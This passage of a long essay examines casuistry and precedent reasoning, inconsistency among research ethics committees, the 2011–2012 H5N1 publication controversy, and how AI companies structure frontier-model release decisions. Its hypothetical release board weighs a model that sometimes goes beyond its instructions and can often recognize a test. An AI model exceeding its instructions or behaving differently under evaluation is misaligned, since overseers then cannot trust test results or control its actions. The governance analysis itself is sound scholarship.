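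The effect of Debbie's case on the next one depends on what each person thought was wrong in it. Jonsen compares a paradigm's influence on nearby cases to one billiard ball striking another, which makes the method seem too predictable, because anyone who knows the speeds and angles can work out where a billiard ball will go. A better image comes from his book with Toulmin, which describes a moral argument's strength as coming from many parallel considerations, "not like links to a chain but like strands to a rope". The verdict on Debbie's doctor is very secure because several considerations support it, including the unclear request, the failure to consult, the untried alternatives and the intent to kill. But this also means that people can rely on different considerations without noticing, until a new case lacks some of them.

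Jonsen treats Debbie's case as a paradigm, along with that of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose parents went to court to have her taken off a ventilator. In such cases, he writes, the arguments on the other side are weak. Paradigms also need to be public, so that people have argued over them and corrected one another. For *Casuistry as bioethical method*, Braunack-Mayer (2001) interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems in their work and analyzed 13 of the interviews. The doctors compared their problems with earlier cases, but these were mostly stories from their own lives, and clear paradigms were often missing. A small group of volunteers cannot show how doctors in general reason, but the finding points to a difficulty for a committee. If each member reasons from private experience, they may all be using casuistry and still have no common case to start from.

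### When a precedent binds

Jonsen's account does not specify how similar two cases must be for the verdict on one to apply to the other. Courts face this problem constantly, because judges are supposed to follow precedent but may "distinguish" it, or decline to follow it, when the new case differs in a way that matters.

In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), the legal philosopher Grant Lamond argues that precedents do not create rules in the ordinary sense, because it would then be hard to explain why later courts may distinguish them so freely. He thinks a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. The philosopher John Horty developed this idea into an exact theory, the "reason model". His *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes how courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, each adding to it when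 it decides a case.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out the formal definitions. A factor is a feature of a case that counts for one side or the other. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and a reason, which is the set of winning-side factors that the judge considered enough to outweigh everything on the losing side. Call the reason R and the losing-side factors L. Suppose a new case has W′ on the side that won before and L′ on the side that lost. The precedent binds if

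R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L,

where ⊆ means "is wholly contained in". In words, the new case must include everything in the recorded reason and must add nothing new on the losing side. The earlier court ranked R above all of L together, so R must also outrank any part of L. But the court never weighed R against a factor outside L, which is why a later court may distinguish a case that has one.

Suppose the imaginary board of seven approves a model for public release. Two factors favor release: the company can withdraw the model later, and the safeguards held up when outsiders attacked them. Three count against it: the model helps with some cyberattacks, it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, and it can often recognize a test. The board records both favorable factors as its reason.

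If the next model has the same two favorable factors and only the cyberattack problem, the board must approve it. If it also gives serious help with biological weapons, the board may distinguish the first decision and refuse, but it must cite the biological danger. It cannot say that the cyberattack problem was enough by itself, because it has already ranked the two favorable factors above that problem. If no outsider has tested the third model's safeguards, half of the recorded reason is missing, so the precedent does not apply. It would still apply if the board had given the power to withdraw the model as its whole reason.

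Some legal theorists prefer to speak of rules. Joseph Raz holds that a later court may narrow an earlier rule by adding a condition, as long as the narrower rule still gives the same result in the original case. The board's rule might become "release a model that we can withdraw and whose safeguards hold, unless it gives serious help with biological weapons". McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's, and Horty proves a similar equivalence for his own model. A board can therefore choose between ranking reasons and narrowing rules largely by which is easier to write down.

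Both accounts assume that the earlier decision has authority over the later one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of Britain's Supreme Court, which can bind the High Court but not be bound by it. A release board can choose to bind itself to its own earlier decisions, but it cannot bind a rival company's board.

### How much one precedent settles

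If each side has five possible factors, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The board's first decision settles a new case only if the case has both favorable factors in the board's reason and no unfavorable factors beyond the three already outweighed. The other three favorable factors can each be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. The same is true of the three outweighed unfavorable factors, so the decision settles 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, or about 6 percent.

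If the reason cites only one favorable factor, the other four can vary. That gives 2⁴ × 2³ = 128 combinations, twice as many, though the model and verdict are the same. In general, a precedent settles 2⁵⁻ʳ × 2ˡ combinations, where *r* is the number of factors its reason cites and *l* is the number of factors on the losing side.

| Factors cited in the reason | Factors on the losing side | Combinations settled | Share of 1,024 |
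|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 512 | 50% |

Paradigm cases are awkward for casuistry. A paradigm case is clear because there is little to be said on the other side, so it settles almost no other cases. Everyone agrees that the Tuskegee study was wrong, but that verdict does not bind anyone judging a study with much stronger arguments in its favor. Past decisions constrain a board most when one consideration prevailed over many serious objections, but members with different moral theories are also most likely to split on those decisions.

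Board members who agree on a verdict but not on the reason, an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense, can still set a usable precedent, but it settles fewer new cases. Suppose three members voted for the first model because the company could withdraw it, and four because the safeguards held. All seven can accept that the two factors together were enough, but they do not all accept that either was enough alone. The only reason they can honestly record is therefore the pair, and the precedent settles 64 combinations instead of 128. Lawyers call this cautious reading *a fortiori*: a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side in every respect. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states it as a test on the two sets of factors.

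Further decisions reduce the number of open combinations only slowly. Ten precedents that each settle 64 combinations would leave at least 384 open. In practice they would leave more, because precedents for the same verdict always overlap. For instance, any two decisions in favor of release both settle the easy case in which all five favorable factors are present and nothing counts against release.

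These shares do not predict how often a board will find its next case already decided, because real models are not random combinations of factors. If a company's new model closely resembles its last one, a single decision may cover much of what the board sees. But treating each factor as either present or absent makes cases look more alike than they are. "Helps with some cyberattacks" could describe both a model that explains a known flaw and one that breaks into a bank unaided. Horty has extended his model of reasoning from cases to features that come in degrees, which requires a finer ranking of reasons.

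Following a precedent can also extend it. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) reports that Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon found that a court may change the law just by applying an earlier rule. Suppose a later model has all five of the original factors and also gives serious help with biological weapons. The board could refuse it but approves it for the same reason as before. The board has now ranked its two favorable factors above four objections rather than three, and the number of settled combinations rises from 64 to 128. The board can no longer distinguish a future model by pointing to the biological danger. Verdicts in already settled cases don't change, but a board that thinks it is only being consistent may give up more freedom than it notices, which is one way a line of decisions can drift.

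### Who decides which similarities matter?

The count depends on an existing list of factors. *When Precedents Clash* describes factors as legally relevant patterns of fact that favor one party, so someone must decide which facts are relevant and which side they favor before comparing cases. In a court, statutes and earlier judgments settle much of this, but a board with no shared moral theory needs another source for its list.

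Beauchamp argues that facts alone yield no verdict on a single case, and the same applies to comparisons between cases. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, and neither contains a rule for picking out the ones that matter. He concludes that "a norm of moral relevance must connect the cases". John Arras, a philosopher and hospital ethicist who was more sympathetic to casuistry, agrees. In *Principles and Particularity*, he mocks the idea that people can grasp the moral essence of a case by "immaculate perception", without relying on anything general. He had already described casuistry in *Getting Down to Cases* as "theory modest" rather than "theory free".

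Arras illustrates the problem with a nursing home director who wants to film patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to study why they refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent. The paradigm of wrongful research is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, whose victims did not consent either. A casuist would point out that the nursing home study is not dangerous, the families have agreed, and an ethics committee will watch over it. These differences may justify going ahead. But someone who thinks research without the subject's own consent is always wrong will reply that the two cases are alike in the one respect that matters. More facts about the nursing home will not settle this disagreement.

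A casuist can answer that people often discover what is relevant by comparing cases. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) discusses a wartime example from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother at first thought they had to give him up, since the Nazis would kill them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were in the same position in Oslo. She could not bear the thought of that family surrendering Marius, and she could find no difference that mattered between him and Jan, so she changed her mind about Jan without needing to deduce her conclusion from a principle.

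The same procedure can test whether a suspected difference between two cases matters. Peter Singer asks why people feel bound to save a child drowning in front of them, even if it ruins their clothes, but not to give up luxuries to save a starving child abroad. One answer is that many others could help the starving child. So Singer changes the first case by adding bystanders at the pond who do nothing. If the duty to rescue remains, the presence of other possible helpers cannot explain the difference.

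This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the test works only if people react to the altered case in the same way. Marius's mother could have replied that a family in Oslo ought to surrender him too, as Campbell himself acknowledges. Paulo adds that the procedure applies to cases that people already see as similar. He argues that the same concern for consistency should lead them to develop more abstract norms for other cases.

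Jonsen compares the new case with one paradigm and a line of cases leading away from it. Carson Strong, a medical ethicist who defends casuistry, would compare it with two or more paradigms. His method is a good answer to the complaint that the verdict depends on where one starts. Someone who compares Debbie only with a murder victim will notice that she never clearly asked to die, and someone who compares her only with the man on the ventilator will notice that she was dying anyway. Someone who uses both comparisons has to consider both features.

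The comparison also gives a list of differences that might be relevant. If the murder was wrong and withdrawing the ventilator was right, at least one difference between them must matter. The differences include what the patient wanted, how close death was, and whether a drug or the disease caused it. But a casuist cannot tell from the two verdicts which of these matter, and Debbie's case shares some features with each. To isolate a single feature, a casuist needs two settled cases that differ only in that feature and have opposite verdicts, and such pairs will be rare in a new field.

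Jonsen later conceded that principles have a role in casuistry. Braunack-Mayer reports that he came to describe a maxim as a "cut-down" version of a principle. The principle of autonomy, for example, might appear in a particular case as "persons have a right to take their own risks". He also wrote that casuistic analysis "does not deny the relevance of principle and theory". These concessions make it hard to maintain that a casuist works from cases alone. They are still compatible with his and Toulmin's claim that people are surer of clear cases than of theories, and with the idea that people learn how much weight to give a principle by seeing it in cases.

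Arras thinks this moderate position is right, and he distinguishes it from the "hard core" casuistry he attributes to Toulmin's early work. In that version, principles merely summarize verdicts already reached. Arras replies that a summary of past judgments can still guide new ones. For example, "Do not reveal a patient's secrets without a good reason" may have come from many past cases, but a doctor can still apply it to a new one.

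### Specification and reflective equilibrium

If casuists need principles, a board might do better to start with principles and specify them, as Beauchamp recommends, following the philosopher Henry Richardson. Supporters of specification hope to replace the vague weighing of one principle against another. A board would gradually write exceptions into its principle instead of asking whether openness outweighs safety in a given case.

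Arras doubts that specifying a principle avoids the weighing. He considers the principle that people may make their own reproductive choices without interference. Someone might specify it by adding an exception for a woman whose judgment is badly impaired and whose choice would cause severe, irreversible harm to her child. But the only reason to add the exception is a belief that, in those circumstances, preventing the harm matters more than the woman's freedom. A feminist critic who rejects that belief will reject the exception too, so the two sides will now disagree about how to word the principle instead of how to decide the case.

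In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, both principles and judgments about cases can be revised. A person starts with the moral judgments she is most confident in, such as that slavery is wrong, and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgments form a coherent set. Beauchamp now accepts this method, and Arras thinks that moderate casuists can accept it too. If so, defenders of principles and defenders of cases disagree mostly about how much to emphasize each.

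The difference is larger for a committee than for one person. Two people can each reach a coherent set of beliefs and still disagree, because they began with different judgments or gave up different ones when a conflict arose. Seven people who tried to reach a single equilibrium would have to agree on nearly everything. With specification, they need to agree on less, but they must still settle the wording of a general norm and its exceptions before they know which cases will arise. With precedent, they need to agree on one verdict and one reason at a time.

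### What the members need to share

Even that lighter demand requires a board to have a list of factors, each already assigned to a side. *When Precedents Clash* and the other formal accounts begin from such a list. Board members also have to be willing to treat an earlier decision as correct even if they voted against it. Otherwise they will reargue the last case each time a new one comes up.

As with maxims, board members need not agree on why a factor counts. They can also resolve some apparent disagreements about which side a factor favors by describing the factor more carefully. One member may count open weights in favor of release because independent researchers can study the model, while another counts them against it because nobody can recall the copies. The board can record these two reasons as separate factors, one for release and one against.

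A deeper disagreement about what is worth protecting would be harder to handle in this way. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* makes this point against Jonsen and Toulmin, whose method relies on phronesis, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to see what a situation calls for. Phronesis requires attention to the goods at stake as well as to the details, and people who disagree about the goods are unlikely to reach a useful consensus by studying the details more closely.

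The imaginary board has a mild form of this problem. Its utilitarian and the member who opposes imposing grave risks on people who never agreed to them could both list "grave risk to strangers" as a factor against release, but only the utilitarian thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh it. They would agree about every model that lacked the factor and every model that had it but offered little in return. They would disagree about the first model to combine a grave risk with a great benefit, and they could not settle the matter from their earlier decisions, because the board had never ranked such a risk against such a benefit.

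## Do ethics committees reach the same verdict on the same case?

Suppose the company appointed a second board of seven, with the same mix of moral outlooks, and gave it the same test results. Each board might be unanimous, yet the two might reach opposite decisions. The model's release would then depend on which board reviewed it. Many research ethics committees have reviewed identical studies, and their decisions give some idea of how often this happens.

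### One study, many committees

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees, which do the work of American institutional review boards. Each has up to 18 members, including lay people, and considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting. A few times a year, the authority sends the same application to several committees and compares their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed two of these exercises and a third that a research team had run on its own.

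In the first exercise, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. In the second, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with a parent. In the third, 12 committees reviewed a trial comparing two common transfusion practices in premature babies. The researchers did not tell these 12 committees that they were being compared.

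| Study under review | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two committees agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 reject | 49% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 reject | 61% |
| Premature babies | 12 | 9 approve, 3 reject | 59% |

A provisional verdict means that the committee wants changes or answers before it approves. The last column, calculated from the verdicts, gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the same exercise reached the same verdict. For the herbal trial, that chance was about 50 percent, the same as the chance that two coin tosses match.

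This makes the committees look less consistent than they are. All 35 committees in the first two exercises agreed that the study should not go ahead as it stood. They also could not question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think some verdicts would have changed if they had been able to. The herbal trial was unusually contentious, so committees probably agree more often about ordinary applications.

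The trial on premature babies is better evidence, because the committees took it for a real application and could get answers to their questions. A researcher attended six of the meetings and spoke by phone to four more committees. One committee approved the trial outright, one rejected it outright, and the other ten asked for written replies. After receiving them, eight of the ten approved the trial and two refused.

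All three committees that refused objected to the researchers' plan to enroll babies by default unless their parents opted out, which they considered invalid consent. Two of them thought this was wrong for any randomized trial, so further details about this one were unlikely to persuade them. Their objection was like that of someone who thinks the nursing home study in Arras's example is wrong simply because the patients cannot consent. Discussion had settled most of the committees' other worries but left this disagreement over a principle.

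### The same verdict for different reasons

Trace and Kolstoe report that earlier researchers, including Abbott and Grady in a 2011 review, found committees fairly consistent in their verdicts but often inconsistent in their reasons. Toulmin described the National Commission's members similarly and took this as a sign that they knew the right answer without needing a theory. Trace and Kolstoe see inconsistent reasons as a fault. They suggest that a committee that rejects a study for reasons no other committee shares may be acting on intuition.

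To measure the inconsistency, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into themes. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal trial raised 130 themes between them, but only eight of these came up in at least half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe then calculated the share of each committee's themes that were this common. The average was 23 percent for the herbal trial, 35 percent for the sleep boxes and 32 percent for the premature babies. Only one committee across the three exercises scored above 50 percent.

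These scores exaggerate the moral disagreement, since most of the less common themes in the herbal exercise were administrative. For example, 37 concerned updates or clarifications to the participant information sheet. A committee can overlook an unclear sentence without having a different view of ethics. But the sleep box committees also disagreed about more serious matters, such as whether involving vulnerable young mothers was a problem or a necessary part of the research.

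Toulmin's defense of agreement without shared reasons works best when the verdict is a plain yes or no. Two committees that approve a study for different reasons have still agreed on what should happen. When the verdict is provisional, however, the researchers must make changes to address the committee's concerns. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of studies of the American system, found that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions. Two such boards might both record "approve with changes" and still disagree about how to run the study.

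A release board's most useful verdict, "yes, with limits", can also hide disagreement about what the limits should be. One board might release a model on condition that the company blocks questions about viruses, and another on condition that it checks users' identities. A count of verdicts would show two approvals, though the public would get a different product in each case.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* counted 61 papers on differences between ethics committees, 31 percent of those it covered. It noted several that found boards interpreting and applying the same guidelines differently. US rules now require a single board to review a study that runs at several sites. This spares researchers from conflicting demands, but the verdict may still depend on which board gets the study, and there is no longer a second verdict to compare it with.

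The evidence on ethics consultants, who advise on the care of individual patients, is thinner. *Clinical Ethics Consultation* compared how two American and two Japanese experts handled the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. Both pairs tried to build consensus among the people involved, but their recommendations differed, as did their assessments of the treatments and of the person deciding for the patient. Four people are too few to represent two countries, but the comparison does show that consultants can share a method and still give different advice.

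Using the same documents does not guarantee agreement either. Kusterbeck reports on a study of the references that clinical ethicists cite when a treatment may be inappropriate. Two of the most cited were professional society statements that define "potentially inappropriate treatment" differently. An ethicist could therefore cite one statement to support withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, while a colleague cited the other to oppose it.

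### Agreement inside a committee and between committees

Toulmin watched only one commission, so he could see that its eleven members usually agreed with one another, but not whether a different group would have reached the same conclusions.

Members of each board can agree with one another even when different boards often reach different verdicts. Suppose 60 percent of the people who might serve on a release board would approve a certain model and 40 percent would reject it. A company draws boards of seven at random from this pool, and on each board everyone joins the initial majority after discussion. Every board is then unanimous, but about 71 percent of boards approve the model and 29 percent reject it, so two boards will disagree about 41 percent of the time. Someone who observed only one board would see its members agree, as Toulmin did, but would not see the disagreement between boards.

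Discussion can also bring boards closer together. If there is a decisive objection to a release, someone on most boards may think of it and persuade the rest, even if most members initially favored release. Comparing boards is therefore a partial test of why members agree, since boards should reach more similar verdicts if their members respond mainly to good arguments than if they respond mainly to one another.

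The English minutes cannot show which of these happened, because they do not record how a discussion developed or who took part. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason why discussions that looked similar in the minutes ended in different verdicts. They point to research on group decisions that suggests possible causes, including a committee's culture, leadership and members' experience.

One reply is that some variation is legitimate. A committee may know that local clinics are short of staff, or that a payment that seems trivial elsewhere would put pressure on poor families in its area. Reasonable people with the same facts can also weigh a risk differently. Trace and Kolstoe expect some inconsistency from any process that relies on moral discussion.

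Local knowledge can justify some of the differences in the English exercises. Thirteen of the 20 committees that reviewed the sleep boxes commented on the use of vouchers as an incentive, and whether vouchers are acceptable could well depend on the families involved. Local knowledge does not explain why committees interpreted "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently, since the same law applied to all of them. Nor does it support the view that opt-out consent is wrong for every randomized trial. If that view is correct, the other committees were wrong to approve the trial, regardless of where they were based.

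Some writers think ethics committees should aim only for "code-consistency", applying the existing rules in the same way. Administrators can promote this with checklists and training, and England's authority already gives its committees a template of ten topics to consider. Trace and Kolstoe object that new research keeps raising questions the rules do not answer. A release board's code would also leave new questions unanswered. The board would have less use for local knowledge than an ethics committee does, because a model on a public interface reaches users in many places.

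### Macklin's committee and the search for a rule

A single committee can also change its position on the same question. One hospital committee spent two years trying to write a policy on blood transfusions for pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses. Macklin (1988), in *The Inner Workings of an Ethics Committee*, describes how the rights of the woman and the fetus complicated a problem that had long troubled doctors. According to Benjamin, the members reversed their position numerous times before "reluctantly" giving up on specific guidelines.

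The committee had a precedent in the settled case of an adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, and had to decide whether pregnancy was a good enough reason to treat this case differently. Physicians who counted the fetus as a second patient could not settle that question from the precedent, which involved only one patient.

Considering cases one at a time would probably not have helped the committee agree, because the physicians could not in good conscience accept any pregnant Witness's refusal of a lifesaving transfusion. A casuist might still say that the committee went wrong by looking for a rule. A policy has to cover a woman who is eight weeks pregnant as well as one who is due tomorrow, and members who cannot agree on both together might agree on each separately. Sunstein would give similar advice to people stuck on a general question.

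The committee eventually left the decision to the patient and her clinician. This respected the members' disagreement, but doctors on the wards could disagree too, so a woman's treatment might depend on which doctor was on duty.

### Order and private experience

Committees may also reach different verdicts because their members have other cases in mind. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from being influenced by the order in which they read cases. In experiments published in 2012, they gave pairs of hypothetical cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities.

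One pair came from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing a man into its path. People who read the pushing case first tended to judge the two acts more alike. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second set of experiments, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were no less susceptible.

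This casts some doubt on Jonsen and Toulmin's claim that people are surer of cases than of principles, at least for hard cases like these. It also raises a problem for Jonsen's practice of starting from a paradigm and working outward, since the starting point may influence the verdict. Strong's advice to compare a case with two or more paradigms may help, though a committee still has to discuss one of them first. But the experiments tested people judging invented cases on their own, and a committee that spends 45 minutes on a real study may correct some of its members' first reactions.

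Private experience could similarly lead committees to disagree. Jonsen and Toulmin argued that everyday moral decisions are casuistic, and Braunack-Mayer examined this factual claim with the Australian doctors. If committee members, like those doctors, draw mostly on stories from their own lives, two committees could reason with equal care from different starting points.

### Two papers on bird flu

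The closest scientific parallel to a model release began in October 2011, when eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US advisory panel, received two unpublished papers with instructions to destroy them after review. The papers described laboratory versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. One paper came from Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that manages the board, had funded the research behind both.

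Full publication might help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, but it might also help someone cause a pandemic. As with open weights, nobody could take the information back. "You can't unring a bell," said Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article republished in *Scientific American*.

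The question soon went to all 22 voting members, who came from biology, medicine, security and law. They discussed it for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On November 21 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, much like releasing a model only to vetted users. The recommendation was not binding, but the US health department accepted it and passed it to the authors and journals.

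In a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013), the members explained that they had unanimously judged the potential harm of full publication to be greater than the benefits. They cited a primary responsibility "to do no harm". At least one member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, changed his mind during the discussions. He was at first "very uncomfortable" with withholding information, which he saw as a slippery slope, but the evidence convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. He therefore agreed with the verdict rather than accepting it as a compromise.

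A different group soon reached the opposite conclusion. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who were directly involved in the research. They read both papers in full and in censored form, and heard from the authors. They preferred that both papers be published in full, after a safety review and a plan for explaining the work to the public. They also agreed that a system for sharing the details with selected people was not workable in the time available.

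The Geneva group had a different task, so this disagreement is less like the one between the English committees than it looks. The organizers had asked the group to find practical solutions and leave the broader social questions aside. Most of those present were academic flu researchers, according to Scientific American, so they were also more likely to know firsthand how the data could be useful. The authors also explained that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to the laboratory animals, which not everyone had understood before.

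### The reversal and the split vote

Because of the new information, the NIH asked the biosecurity board to reconsider, and the board met on March 29 and 30. Members had two hours to read revised versions of the papers in silence, then heard from the authors, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. In November they had chosen selective sharing, but Francis Collins, the NIH director, told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up quickly. That left them to choose between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all.

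The 18 voting NSABB members present agreed unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should be published in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In a public statement covered by CIDRAP News in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), the board said that new information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation". The health secretary agreed with both recommendations in an April 20 statement listed in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

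NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They expected the data to help with surveillance and vaccine decisions. They also feared that if the United States withheld the information, other countries would become less willing to cooperate against pandemics.

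The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus, and that the information was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the benefits would come soon. Wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had, so focusing too much on the published changes could lead health officials to miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

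Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, went further in a letter that soon leaked, which CIDRAP News described in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He wrote that NIH officials had designed the meeting's agenda to produce the outcome it reached, though he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did similar research, he said, and had a stake in the decision. He also objected that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke, so the board could not check the claim that the data would help surveillance. He called the classified security briefing "useless" and warned that the same problem would return with Fouchier's next paper.

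Osterholm's own research center publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher reported the same charge for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publication, said the letter made "very valid points". Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the accusation point by point. She attributed some of it to misunderstandings and noted that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

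The dispute bears on Benjamin's conditions for a consensus with moral weight, which include access to all the relevant expertise and freedom from pressure. Many of the board's scientists depended on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favored publishing both papers, admitted the risk of offending the agency had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Financial dependence can affect members' judgment even if they don't fear revenge, and employees who sit on an AI company's release board have a closer tie to the company than these scientists had to the NIH.

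### What divided the biosecurity board

In their published reasons, the two sides disagreed mostly about facts and forecasts. They read the same paper and differed over whether the virus it described was highly dangerous, how soon someone could misuse the information, and how much it would help health officials. The minority explicitly agreed with the majority that global cooperation is important and that risky research needs better policies.

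The vote on Kawaoka's paper supports this reading. If the six dissenters had thought it always wrong to publish such work, they would have opposed that paper too. They accepted it because his team had used a less virulent strain. If the twelve had thought science must always be open, those who took part in November could hardly have backed the first recommendation.

A difference in values may still underlie the estimates. Scientific American quotes Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, as saying that even the twelve were "uneasy" about how dangerous Fouchier's virus might be. People who share a doubt can disagree about who should have to resolve it. The board's stated policy favored publication unless the information posed a significant, near-term risk, or a risk that no benefit could justify. Osterholm appealed instead to the precautionary principle, which gives more weight to avoiding grave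 and irreversible harm when the evidence is incomplete. A member could vote either way on the same evidence, depending on whether they started from the policy or the principle.

The split also arose partly because there was no option between publishing the paper openly and suppressing it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces this to a 1985 US directive, under which the results of fundamental research were either open or classified. Classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in ordinary, unclassified laboratories. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access, so some of the twelve may have voted for publication only because they thought suppressing the paper was worse. People with different estimates of the risk can agree on releasing a model only to vetted users, but a release board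 loses that option if the company will only consider open weights or no release.

The lack of an agreed precedent made the decision harder, but the board had handled an earlier case in 2005, when it reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 "Spanish flu" virus and recommended full publication. Keim later said that this work had raised many of the same issues, and he regretted that the board had not had more time to consider it. Yet in their January 2012 article, the members called their new recommendation "unprecedented" and did not discuss the 2005 decision. They compared their situation with that of physicists working on nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and with the Asilomar conference of 1975. Before that conference, biologists had paused some genetic research until they could agree on safety rules.

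A board that followed precedent would have had to explain how the bird flu papers differed from those of 2005. That might have been easy, but members would have had to say which feature of the new work justified secrecy, and they could have returned to it in March. Instead, the board reported that month that no specific guidelines existed for weighing such experiments. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, reviewers of several later papers, including one on synthesizing the horsepox virus, also decided in favor of publication. The criteria for withholding details remain unsettled, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop them.

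## Who decides whether a frontier model is released, and by what rules?

The biosecurity board could only advise on the bird flu papers, and the US health department made the decision. Most people who review frontier models also only advise, and the company that built the model and hopes to sell it decides whether to release it.

### Inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews each major release under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions within the group. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive decides whether to follow them. The group cannot "filibuster", because the chief executive can decide without waiting for it if necessary. An IRB has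 more power, because hospital officials cannot approve a study it has refused.

The main check on the chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. In 2024 OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair the committee. The committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025), and the full board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the committee to approve each release, so the committee must intervene to stop one.

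Outsiders take part in OpenAI's release decisions if the company asks them to. Its Safety Advisory Group may seek opinions from independent experts, and Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to advise it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, redacted where it thinks necessary. Employees, but not the public, have the right to request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

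The staff behind this process have been changing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists the head of safety systems among several senior people who had recently left. With this turnover and one-year terms, the group could easily forget why it decided an earlier case as it did unless it keeps good records.

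Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The board and the trust usually don't have to approve the decision, but both must do so if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

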